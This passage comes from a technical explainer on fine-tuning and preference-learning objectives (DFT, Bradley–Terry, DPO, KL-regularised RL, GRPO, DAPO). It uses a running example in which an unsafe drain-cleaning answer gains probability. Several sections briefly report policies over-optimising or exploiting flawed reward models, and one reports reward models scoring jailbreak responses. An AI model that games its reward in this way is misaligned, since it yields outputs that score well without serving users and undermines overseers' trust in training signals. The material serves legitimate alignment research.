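In dynamic fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues instead multiply each token's loss by the token's current probability, which they treat as a constant when computing the gradient. Ordinary fine-tuning, written as a reinforcement learning update, rewards only an exact match with the demonstration and divides that reward by the model's probability for it, so a demonstrated token with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Multiplying by the probability cancels this weight.

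This also changes the ideal solution from copying the demonstrators' distribution to always choosing their most common token. If we treat each drain answer as one token, dynamic fine-tuning maximises the chance that an answer sampled from the model matches one sampled from the demonstrators. With shares of 50, 30 and 20%, copying those shares gives a match 38% of the time, while always answering A gives one 50% of the time. Training therefore does part of what greedy decoding would otherwise do.

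On the same 100,000 worked solutions, dynamic fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's average score to 31.6, compared with 18.0 for ordinary fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by sampling at temperature 1, so some of the gain may come from concentrating probability on answers that were already likely, which can raise the score by itself. On factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, but dynamic fine-tuning lowered it to 30.1%. A fact that the model hasn't learned has a low probability, so dynamic fine-tuning gives it little weight. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead subtracts the model's current chance of success from the weight, so that training concentrates on what the model can't yet do.

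Li and colleagues want the model to keep more of its alternative responses. A typical dataset has only one response per prompt, and cross-entropy keeps pushing that response's probability towards 1. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise warns that small datasets narrow the model to the few responses it has seen. The simplest form of Li and colleagues' method, GEM, moves probability to the demonstrated token only from the model's current most probable token, and stops once the demonstrated token is the most probable. The ideal solution of the general form is exactly the demonstrators' distribution raised to a power below 1 and renormalised.

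One experiment used GEM, with a power of 0.7, to fine-tune the open model Llama-3.1-8B for three passes over a dataset of chat responses. The entropy of the model's output was 0.76, compared with 0.42 after ordinary fine-tuning. Given 100 attempts at each programming problem, the GEM model solved 82.5% of the problems at least once, and the ordinary model solved 75.5%. With a single attempt the two did about equally well, at 32.6% for GEM and 32.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, so the added variety helped only when someone drew many responses and could pick out a good one.

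Raising the distribution to a power below 1 makes every rare response more common, including unsafe ones. In the version of the drain example with 5% unsafe demonstrations, a power of 0.7 would raise the ideal probability of D to 8.5%. A developer who uses such a loss has more reason to filter the data first.

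## What does reward learning optimise?

Demonstrations give a model answers to copy, but no information about which of two answers is better. Reward learning gets this information from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. Most people find choosing easier than scoring. For example, a rater may not know whether a response deserves a reward of 7.3 or 8.1, but may confidently choose the safer or more accurate of two (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

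### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their results against each other. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what it assumes about annotators. Each response has one true value r. An annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the one with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, then

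P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal rewards, half of annotators prefer each one. A reward gap of 1, like the one between B and C in the drain example, means 73% of annotators prefer the better response. A gap of 2 means 88%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. These percentages depend on the assumed distribution of the biases. With a standard normal distribution instead of the logistic one, a gap of 1 would mean 84%.

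Training chooses the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the loss for one comparison is

L = −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

When the model scores C 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 on a vote for C and 1.31 on a vote for B. If 73% of annotators vote for C, the average loss is 0.58, the lowest possible. Widening the gap to 3 would raise the average to 0.86, because the loss on each vote for B would be much larger. As in supervised fine-tuning, the gradients from the two kinds of vote cancel when the predicted share equals the real one.

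If every annotator prefers C, no opposing preferences limit the gap, so it grows for as long as training continues. The size of a gap therefore reflects how much annotators agree, which may differ from how much the choice matters. Correcting a typo that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than removing a dangerous error that only some people recognise.

Reward-learning data are also sparse. A response usually appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to infer its score from its resemblance to other text. Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of competing models, and where 130 models averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each. They prove that, under some smoothness conditions, the learned gaps between scores approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

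### What comparisons leave open

The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices, so the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the drain answers fit the data exactly as well as 10, 11, 12 and 13. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt.

Methods that only rank responses to the same prompt, such as best-of-n, don't need absolute scores, but a safety threshold does. Suppose a safety model trained on comparisons gives responses A, B and C a score of 2 and D a score of −1, and the system blocks every response below zero. Subtracting 5 from all four scores would fit the comparisons equally well, but the system would then block everything. If every response to a prompt is dangerous, the comparisons only show which is the least dangerous.

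One remedy is to let annotators reject all the responses on offer. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) gives this option a reward of zero, which fixes the constant. The reward of a response is then the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks it over rejection. If 90% of annotators would accept a response shown alone, its reward is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and a negative reward means most would reject it.

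The zero point is easily misplaced. If rejections make up a tenth of such data and a developer resamples the data to make them half, every reward falls by 2.2, and the response that 90% would accept looks borderline. In Rho and Lee's experiments, best-of-n returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses with 32 candidates as with one. Their method, which draws candidates in small batches and can decline to answer, cut these failures by 70% on a film-review sentiment task.

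*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collects separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and has annotators label each response safe or unsafe. It trains a cost model on the harmlessness data, with an extra loss term that pushes the cost of unsafe responses above zero and that of safe ones below. In effect, each label is a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is exactly zero.

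The rankings can still outweigh the labels, because K responses to a prompt have K labels but K(K−1)/2 comparisons. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example with about five responses, in which a safe response ranked below an even safer one gets a cost of 0.1, on the unsafe side. Dai and colleagues also constrain only the average cost during reinforcement learning, because it is hard to guarantee a limit for every response. Some responses can therefore still be unsafe, as with Wachi and colleagues' average safety score. In the drain example, if A, B and C each had a cost of −1 and D a cost of 3, the reference model would have an average cost of −0.6 and meet a limit of zero.

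Sun and colleagues suggest comparing responses to different prompts, which would leave one undetermined constant for the whole dataset instead of one per prompt. This improved their reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were similar. However, their annotators were other reward models, which can score any text, and people may find it much harder to compare, for example, an answer about a drain with a poem.

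### When annotators disagree for a reason

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement as noise around one true value. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies disagreement caused by factors missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income or the instructions they followed. The paper calls these factors hidden context.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it is worth 1.2 units on average. But users prefer the response without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores mentioning the grant 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

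Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another response. The proof adds a small penalty on large scores so that unanimous votes don't produce infinite gaps between scores. Each response's score settles where the model's predicted number of wins for it roughly matches the actual number, so responses with more wins get higher scores.

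Suppose 70% of annotators miss the toxic gas in the drain example and rank the responses D, C, B, A from best to worst, while the other 30% notice it and rank them C, B, A, D.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0 | 0 | 30% | 10% |
| B | 100% | – | 0 | 30% | 43% |
| C | 100% | 100% | – | 30% | 77% |
| D | 70% | 70% | 70% | – | 70% |

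The reward model ranks C first, although 70% of annotators prefer D to C. The Borda count protects users from D, the dangerous answer, here, but only because the data also include A and B. If annotators compared only C and D, D would win. Annotators can also gain by voting dishonestly, a known weakness of the Borda count in elections. If the 70% who like D ranked C last, C's average would drop to 30% and D would come first.

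Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, the learned ranking usually agrees with the ranking by average value. But they also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, however many it has, because comparisons don't show how strongly people prefer one response to another.

To test the consequences for safety, they trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then had the models score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, but was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response.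 A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%.

Their own method learns a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. Ranking responses by the 1% quantile of that distribution, a score near its low end, penalises those on which the two kinds of judgement conflict. The better of two versions reduced the harmful preferences to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. These results measure the reward model's rankings, and a chatbot trained on those rankings might behave differently.

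### Cycles and the game-theoretic alternative

A population's preferences can also form a cycle, which no set of scores can represent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a decisive disadvantage of score-based models. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. The goal is the policy

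π* = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies. No other policy can beat it in more than half of comparisons.

Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three groups of people. The first group prefers response 2 to response 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Each group is indifferent between all other pairs. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, each response beats one of the others about two thirds of the time and loses to the other about as often. Response 1 has a slightly higher Borda count than the others, so a policy that maximises the learned reward always returns response 1. A small change in the groups' sizes would make the policy always return response 2 instead. The Nash policy returns responses 1 and 2 with probability 34% each and response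 3 with probability 32%, and these probabilities change only gradually as the groups' sizes change.

This solution's guarantee holds only if the system samples from it. A decoder that always took the most probable response would return response 1 or response 2 every time. Response 1 loses to response 2 in 66% of comparisons, and response 2 loses to response 3 in 67%.

The Nash solution can also be more dangerous than the Borda count. In the table above, D beats every alternative 70% of the time, so the Nash policy always returns D. A preference model represents a majority's mistake more faithfully, but that doesn't help when the majority is wrong about a hazard such as toxic gas.

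Munos and colleagues train the policy by generating one response from it and another from an opponent, such as a mixture of the current and initial policies. The first response's reward is the estimated probability that it is preferred to the second. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same kind of objective to diffusion models.

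### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that the exact size of a reward doesn't matter, because any transformation that preserves the order of responses leads to the same optimum. They therefore propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response wins its comparison, and using the classifier's logit as the reward. Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifiers generally chose better responses than Bradley–Terry models, though the Bradley–Terry models were better when less than 10% of the labels were wrong.

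The tests used best-of-n with 500 candidates, partly because training a separate language model for every run would have cost too much. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, but reinforcement learning maximises their average, which also depends on the gaps between them. With the drain rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, always returning C earns 2, and returning A or D with equal probability earns an average of 1.5. If D's reward rises to 10, the order stays the same, but the second policy's average rises to 5, well above the first policy's 2.

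*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Razin and others that training results depend on both a reward model's accuracy and how much its scores vary across the policy's responses to a prompt.

### Checkers, rubrics and written judgements

For some tasks, developers can replace annotators with a program that returns 1 if a response passes a test and 0 if it fails. The program's output is called a checkable or verifiable reward. The average reward is then the probability of passing, and no constant remains undetermined. The tests can go beyond mathematics and code. For example, Malik and colleagues use programs to check instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

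A checker can make mistakes, and it scores only the properties it tests. Malik and colleagues verified all their maths examples by hand because programs often fail to extract the final answer correctly. A checker that looks only for the letter u would give full marks to a response that avoids the letter but recommends mixing drain cleaners.

Rubrics extend this approach to answers that no program can grade. A rubric lists criteria, a language model judges whether the response meets each one, and a formula combines the results. For the drain question, a rubric might give one point for naming a suitable tool, one for explaining the steps, and minus five for a dangerous instruction. A would then score 0, B 1 and C 2. If D earns both points but also contains a dangerous instruction, it scores −3. Without the penalty, it would tie with C. The rubric makes the safety judgement explicit, but somebody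 has to foresee the danger and the judging model has to recognise it. For the safety part of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o apply rubrics for different kinds of request, then checked every example themselves.

Generative reward models are language models that output their judgement as text, often after writing out their reasons. In the 2025 results of Malik and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct maths answer 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best conventional reward model. The conventional model scored higher on average, 84.1 to 79.5, and was much better at detecting off-topic answers.

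Written verdicts still have to be converted into numbers before reinforcement learning can use them. In *EnGRICH* (2026), a generative reward model judges pairs of responses in a tournament, and two losses eliminate a response. The winner gets a reward of 1, the last-placed response gets 0, and the others get evenly spaced rewards in between. These rewards again don't measure absolute quality, since the winner gets 1 even if every response is bad. They also don't reflect how much better one response is than another, because a narrow win and a clear one get the same reward.

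The learned score is still used alongside these methods. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ends with reinforcement learning on 75,815 prompts, using rewards from a conventional reward model and a length penalty.

### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25% on those. Some questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several right answers. They test whether a model prefers every right answer to every wrong one without strongly favouring one right answer over another.

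Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in two practical uses. For best-of-n, they drew 16 responses per prompt from one language model and let each of 113 reward models choose among them. The quality of the chosen responses correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm). Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results. These models had started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO.

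Other studies also found that benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the results of reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate runs with two generative reward models that had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance collapsed in one, an example of over-optimising a flawed reward. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, predicted outcomes better than two earlier benchmarks of this kind, but its rank correlation was only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO.

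One likely reason is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, many of them from other models, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward model scores the policy's own responses. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) therefore recommends testing a new reward model on the policy's output. The developer draws about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts and scores them with the old and new reward models. For each prompt, the developer calculates the covariance between a given behaviour and the change in reward, then averages the covariances across prompts. A positive average predicts that training with the new reward model will produce more of that behaviour than training with the old one.

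In the drain example, suppose a new reward model lowers D's reward from 3 to −3 and leaves the others unchanged. Under the reference model's probabilities, the covariance between returning D and the change in reward is 0.1 × (−6) − 0.1 × (−0.6) = −0.54, so the forecast is that D will become rarer. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the covariance. The decoding settings can change it, and the recipe specifies those that reinforcement learning will use. With greedy decoding, all 16 responses to the drain question would be A, so the covariance would be zero.

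## What does reinforcement learning on the reward maximise, and what is its solution?

Given a reward r(x,y), the simplest goal for reinforcement learning is to maximise its average. The solution is a policy that always returns the highest-scoring response, because moving probability to that response from any lower-scoring one raises the average. In the drain example, this policy always returns D, the answer that produces toxic gas, and earns a reward of 3. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any division of probability among them is equally good.

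Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this outcome "distribution collapse". A perfect reward model wouldn't prevent it. If D's reward were −3, the optimal policy would always return C. Korbak and colleagues accept that people may want only the best output in tasks such as translation, but point out that a policy with a single response no longer shows how uncertain the model is. They also cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made the text less fluent or less varied.

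### The KL-regularised objective

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖πref)

The positive number β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given departure from the reference. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most implementations of the method still used a penalty for such departures in 2026.

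To find the solution, we start by writing the KL divergence as an average over the policy's own responses, which puts both terms into one average:

J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x))]

Taking out a factor of −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

J(π) = −β E[log(π(y|x) / (πref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)))]

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1 over all responses. Its actual sum is Z(x) = Σ πref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), so we divide by that and define

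π*(y|x) = πref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing the denominator with Z(x)π*(y|x) then leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on the policy, and it is zero exactly when π = π*. The solution is therefore the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β) and renormalised, which is also called the tilted distribution. The calculation below applies this to the drain example with β = 1.

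| Response | Reference probability | exp(r) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.085 |
| B | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.20 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 0.314 |
| D (unsafe) | 0.10 | 20.09 | 2.009 | 0.427 |

The products add up to Z = 4.70. D is now the most likely output, with more than four times its reference probability. The average reward has risen from 1.0 to 2.08 at a KL divergence of 0.54, so the objective is 1.55. Always returning D would give a reward of 3 and a divergence of 2.30, so the objective would be 0.70, less than the 1.0 of the unchanged reference model.

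During training, the algorithm samples responses and gives each one a penalised reward, r − β log(π/πref). At the solution this quantity is the same for every response, so moving probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. For D it is 3 − log(0.427/0.10), and for A it is 0 − log(0.085/0.40), both of which equal 1.55.

The choice of β changes the result considerably:

| β | A | B | C | D (unsafe) | Average reward | KL divergence |
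|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.288 | 0.238 | 1.55 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 | 2.08 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.203 | 0.749 | 2.69 | 1.40 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 2.30 |

The penalty holds D back only because D is rare in the reference model, and it contains no information about toxic gas. Correcting D's reward to −3 would lower D's probability much further, to 0.2% at β = 1, but no finite reward can bring a probability to zero. A reward of minus infinity for every unsafe response and zero for every safe one would turn the tilted distribution into the reference model conditioned on safety. Korbak and colleagues describe such a target for a dialogue system that must never curse.

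The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two responses differ in reward by r, the odds that an annotator prefers the better one are exp(r) to 1. For C and B these odds are 2.72 to 1, and at β = 1 tilting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by the same factor. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it multiplies the ratio by 2.72 to the tenth power, or about 22,000. D's probability then exceeds 0.999, so with rewards on this scale the penalty does little to prevent collapse.

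Developers usually find β by trial and error. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier summarisation study in which human ratings improved as the policy first moved away from the reference, then fell as it began to exploit the reward model.

### Belief update or safeguard?

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. Training is then variational inference, a search for the distribution closest to the posterior among those the network can represent.

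On this view, developers can fail by choosing the wrong target or by approximating the right one badly. D's probability of 0.427 comes from choosing the wrong target, because even perfect training would produce it. Korbak and colleagues argue that the method works because of the penalty, not because it maximises reward. Their evidence is that maximising reward alone degrades the text, while a method that minimises a KL divergence to a similar target without reinforcement learning gets comparable results. They admit that the theory so far gives little help in choosing β.

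On a different view, the penalty is only a safeguard, needed because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar text and because a policy that narrows too early stops exploring. If variety has value, developers should include it in the reward. With a reliable reward, a policy that always gave the best response would be fine, especially if the model's job is to make decisions rather than to represent a range of possible texts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives both kinds of reason for the penalty, which is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate and to preserve the variety of its responses.

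Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, can replace the KL penalty. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts. With 1 billion parameters, the better runs produced summaries that another language model preferred to the reference summaries 50–55% of the time, compared with 30–35% before training. But a run with no bonus reached about 50%. With 2.8 billion parameters, all of these runs over-optimised the reward and ended up no better than the fine-tuned starting model. A well-tuned KL penalty still worked at a learning rate ten times higher.

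The formula suggests why. An entropy bonus has the same solution as a KL penalty whose reference model makes every possible text equally likely. If we add a million nonsense strings with zero reward to the drain example, then at β = 1 they take 99.997% of the probability. Under a KL penalty, they would keep roughly the tiny probability they had in the reference model. The experiment is consistent with both views, since a uniform distribution is both a bad prior and a bad safeguard. The views differ when the reward is reliable, because only the safeguard view then allows developers to drop the penalty.

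### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to avoid both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, so nobody can compute it for a real model. But it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Z(x) therefore cancels:

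P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log(π*(y₁|x)/πref(y₁|x)) − β log(π*(y₂|x)/πref(y₂|x)))

For C and B at β = 1, the two logarithms are 0.45 and −0.55. Their difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% preference for C, as the original rewards do.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts the model in training in place of π* and fits it to the annotators' choices:

L = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)))

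This is the loss for training a reward model, with β log(π/πref) in place of the reward. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO.

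With unlimited comparisons of all four drain responses and a network that can represent any distribution, DPO would reach the same tilted distribution, including the 0.427 probability for D if the annotators' choices reflect the faulty rewards. Real datasets constrain the policy less. If annotators compared only B and C, a policy that gives them probabilities of 0.017 and 0.031 would have the same loss as one that gives them 0.173 and 0.314, and the remaining probability could go to D. Lambert describes a variant that adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response to keep its absolute probability high.

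The policy that training reaches also depends on what the network can represent. *Towards Efficient and Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π*), while DPO corresponds to minimising KL(π*‖π). Both are zero when the policy π equals the target π*. If the network can't represent π*, reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on the target's main modes, while DPO tends to spread probability over all the modes and the low-probability regions between them.

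### A solution that has to be sampled

The tilted distribution maximises the objective only if the system samples from it unaltered. Suppose training has reached the solution for β = 1, and a decoder then halves the temperature over whole responses. This squares each response's probability and renormalises the distribution, which raises D from 0.427 to 0.573. Training with β = 0.5 would have given 0.749, so halving the temperature is not the same as halving β.

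We can see the difference by splitting the penalty into two parts:

−β KL(π‖πref) = β H(π) + β E[log πref(y|x)]

The first part favours variety, and the second favours responses that were common in the reference model. Halving β halves both parts, whereas halving the temperature halves only the first, so common responses keep more of their advantage. For example, A has a probability of 0.023 when the temperature is halved, compared with 0.007 when β is halved.

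In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) point out that the reward formula also applies to changes made after training, and use it to calculate the reward that a change of prompt implicitly maximises. For the halved temperature, the formula gives implied rewards of 0, 1.7, 3.3 and 4.6 for A to D, compared with 0, 2, 4 and 6 for the halved β. Halving the temperature in effect replaces the learned reward with one that is also higher for common responses.

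Taking the mode changes the outcome even more. At β = 2 the mode is C, so a developer who tests the policy by always choosing the most probable response sees only safe answers. Users who sample from the same policy get D 24% of the time. At β = 1 the danger is reversed, with D in 43% of sampled responses and in every response chosen by argmax. (Real decoders apply the temperature to each token, which produces yet another distribution.)

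### Changing β after training

Decoding-time realignment, the method of Liu and colleagues, changes β deliberately without training a new model. The ratio π*/πref equals exp(r/β) up to a constant, so raising it to a power λ has the same effect as dividing β by λ:

solution for β/λ ∝ πref(y|x) × (π*(y|x)/πref(y|x))^λ

With λ = 2, the drain example gives D a probability of 0.749, exactly as training with β = 0.5 would.

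Renormalising over all possible responses is impossible in practice, so the method applies the formula to each token. It multiplies the trained model's logits by λ and the reference model's by 1 − λ, adds the results and samples from the softmax. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, setting it to 1 gives the trained model, and larger values move further from the reference model than training did.

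The accuracy of this shortcut depends on which responses share an opening. If C and D share one opening and A and B another, the token-level rule with λ = 2 gives D a probability of 0.748, almost the exact value. If D shares its opening with A instead, and B with C, the result is only 0.519. Training barely changed the probability of the opening A and D share, because A lost about as much probability as D gained. Doubling the effect of training on those first tokens therefore changes little, and later tokens can't raise D's probability above that of its opening.

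Liu and colleagues tested the method on summarisation against models retrained at each value of β. They used values of λ from 0.5 to 10 and had a language model judge the outputs for 1,000 prompts. The two approaches performed similarly, and both indicated that the original β of 0.1 was too high. They also asked a chatbot how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at λ = 0 and refused with a warning at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but the text was breaking down. The method roughly doubles decoding time and memory because both models have to run, so they also suggest using it only to choose a β for retraining.

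### What GRPO maximises

Much recent work on reasoning uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Each response gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

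If one of four answers to a maths question is right and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58 each. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, subject to a KL penalty.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO has a different solution, although it appears to maximise the same objective with less computation. They look for policies that GRPO would leave unchanged, ignoring the clipping that limits each update. The solution differs for two reasons. First, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes their scale. Second, GRPO estimates the penalty KL(π‖πref) from sampled responses, but the gradient it uses leaves out the effect of changing the policy on which responses are sampled.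 The result is the gradient of KL(πref‖π) instead.

For large groups, the solution satisfies

π(y|x) = πref(y|x) / (1 − (r(x,y) − m)/(βd))

where m and d are the average and standard deviation of the reward under π itself. A fraction replaces the exponential. Solving this numerically for the drain example at β = 1 gives the following probabilities.

| Solution at β = 1 | A | B | C | D (unsafe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
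| Tilted distribution | 0.085 | 0.173 | 0.314 | 0.427 |
| GRPO, large groups | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.183 | 0.530 |

GRPO returns the dangerous answer more often and the best safe answer much less often.

When a question has only two possible answers, Vojnovic and Yun prove that GRPO with large groups gives the higher-reward answer a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). At β = 0.04, then the default in a widely used software library, this is 99.8%. The bound holds however small the answer's lead in reward and however rare it was in the reference model, as long as it was possible. The tilted distribution, by contrast, depends on the size of the lead. With the same β and a lead of 0.1, an answer that started at 1% would rise to only 11%. GRPO can therefore turn a small and possibly mistaken difference in a learned reward model's scores into near certainty. This matters less with a checker, because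 its rewards differ by a full point or not at all.

Vojnovic and Yun also show that leaving out the division by the standard deviation and correcting the penalty's gradient restores the usual objective and produces essentially the tilted distribution.

### Training without the penalty

Some developers now omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits it on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. Its developers also replaced the learned reward model, which can be exploited, with a simple rule that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. This fits the view that the KL penalty is a safeguard, since a more reliable reward makes the safeguard less necessary.

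Without the KL penalty, the objective is the expected reward alone, which here depends only on the chance of a correct answer. Every policy that is always right is optimal, whether it uses many different solutions or repeats one. A very small KL penalty would keep the correct responses in their reference proportions, because they all earn the same reward, which multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Without any penalty, the outcome depends on the algorithm and the starting point. Lambert reports a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original model, even when many others score equally well. So dropping the penalty doesn't necessarily remove the reference's influence.

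DAPO still limits individual updates through clipping. In the usual setting, the objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its value when the responses were sampled. The developers found that this limit held back rare tokens and that the responses in some groups had become nearly identical, so they raised it to 1.28. Clipping limits how fast a probability changes, but not how much it changes over many rounds of sampling. If a token's probability rose by a factor of 1.28 each round, it could go from 0.01 to above 0.9 in 19 rounds.

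DAPO trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B to an average of 50% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 30% for basic GRPO. The largest single gain, from 42% to 50%, came with a rule that discards questions on which all sampled answers are right or all are wrong. The published comparison doesn't test the KL penalty separately, so it doesn't show whether removing the penalty helped. The developers measured these scores with a top-p of 0.7, which excludes less probable tokens, so the scores don't describe plain sampling from the trained policy.

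Other papers also train without the KL penalty. *UloRL* (2025) removes it when training on very long outputs, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) uses DAPO without it in all three of its reinforcement learning stages. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) keeps a penalty but changes its form to prevent the loss of variety. One version uses KL(πref‖π), so the policy has to cover everything the reference model could return, as in supervised fine-tuning. According to Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, GRPO's own penalty in effect uses the same order.

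## Why do systems not search for the most probable answer?

Every training method described so far produces a distribution over responses. The simplest way to use it would be to return the mode, the most probable response, in the hope that a well-trained model gives its best answer the highest probability. Systems don't do this because finding the mode can take far too much computation, and the mode is often a bad answer.

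### Beam search and exact search

Greedy decoding is fast, but it can choose the wrong opening, as in the earlier "Yes" and "No" example. Beam search lowers this risk by keeping several partial responses. At each step it extends all of them with every possible token and keeps only the n most probable results, where n is the beam size. A beam of size 2 keeps both "Yes" (0.6) and "No" (0.4) after the first step, so it finds the mode, which has a probability of 0.36.

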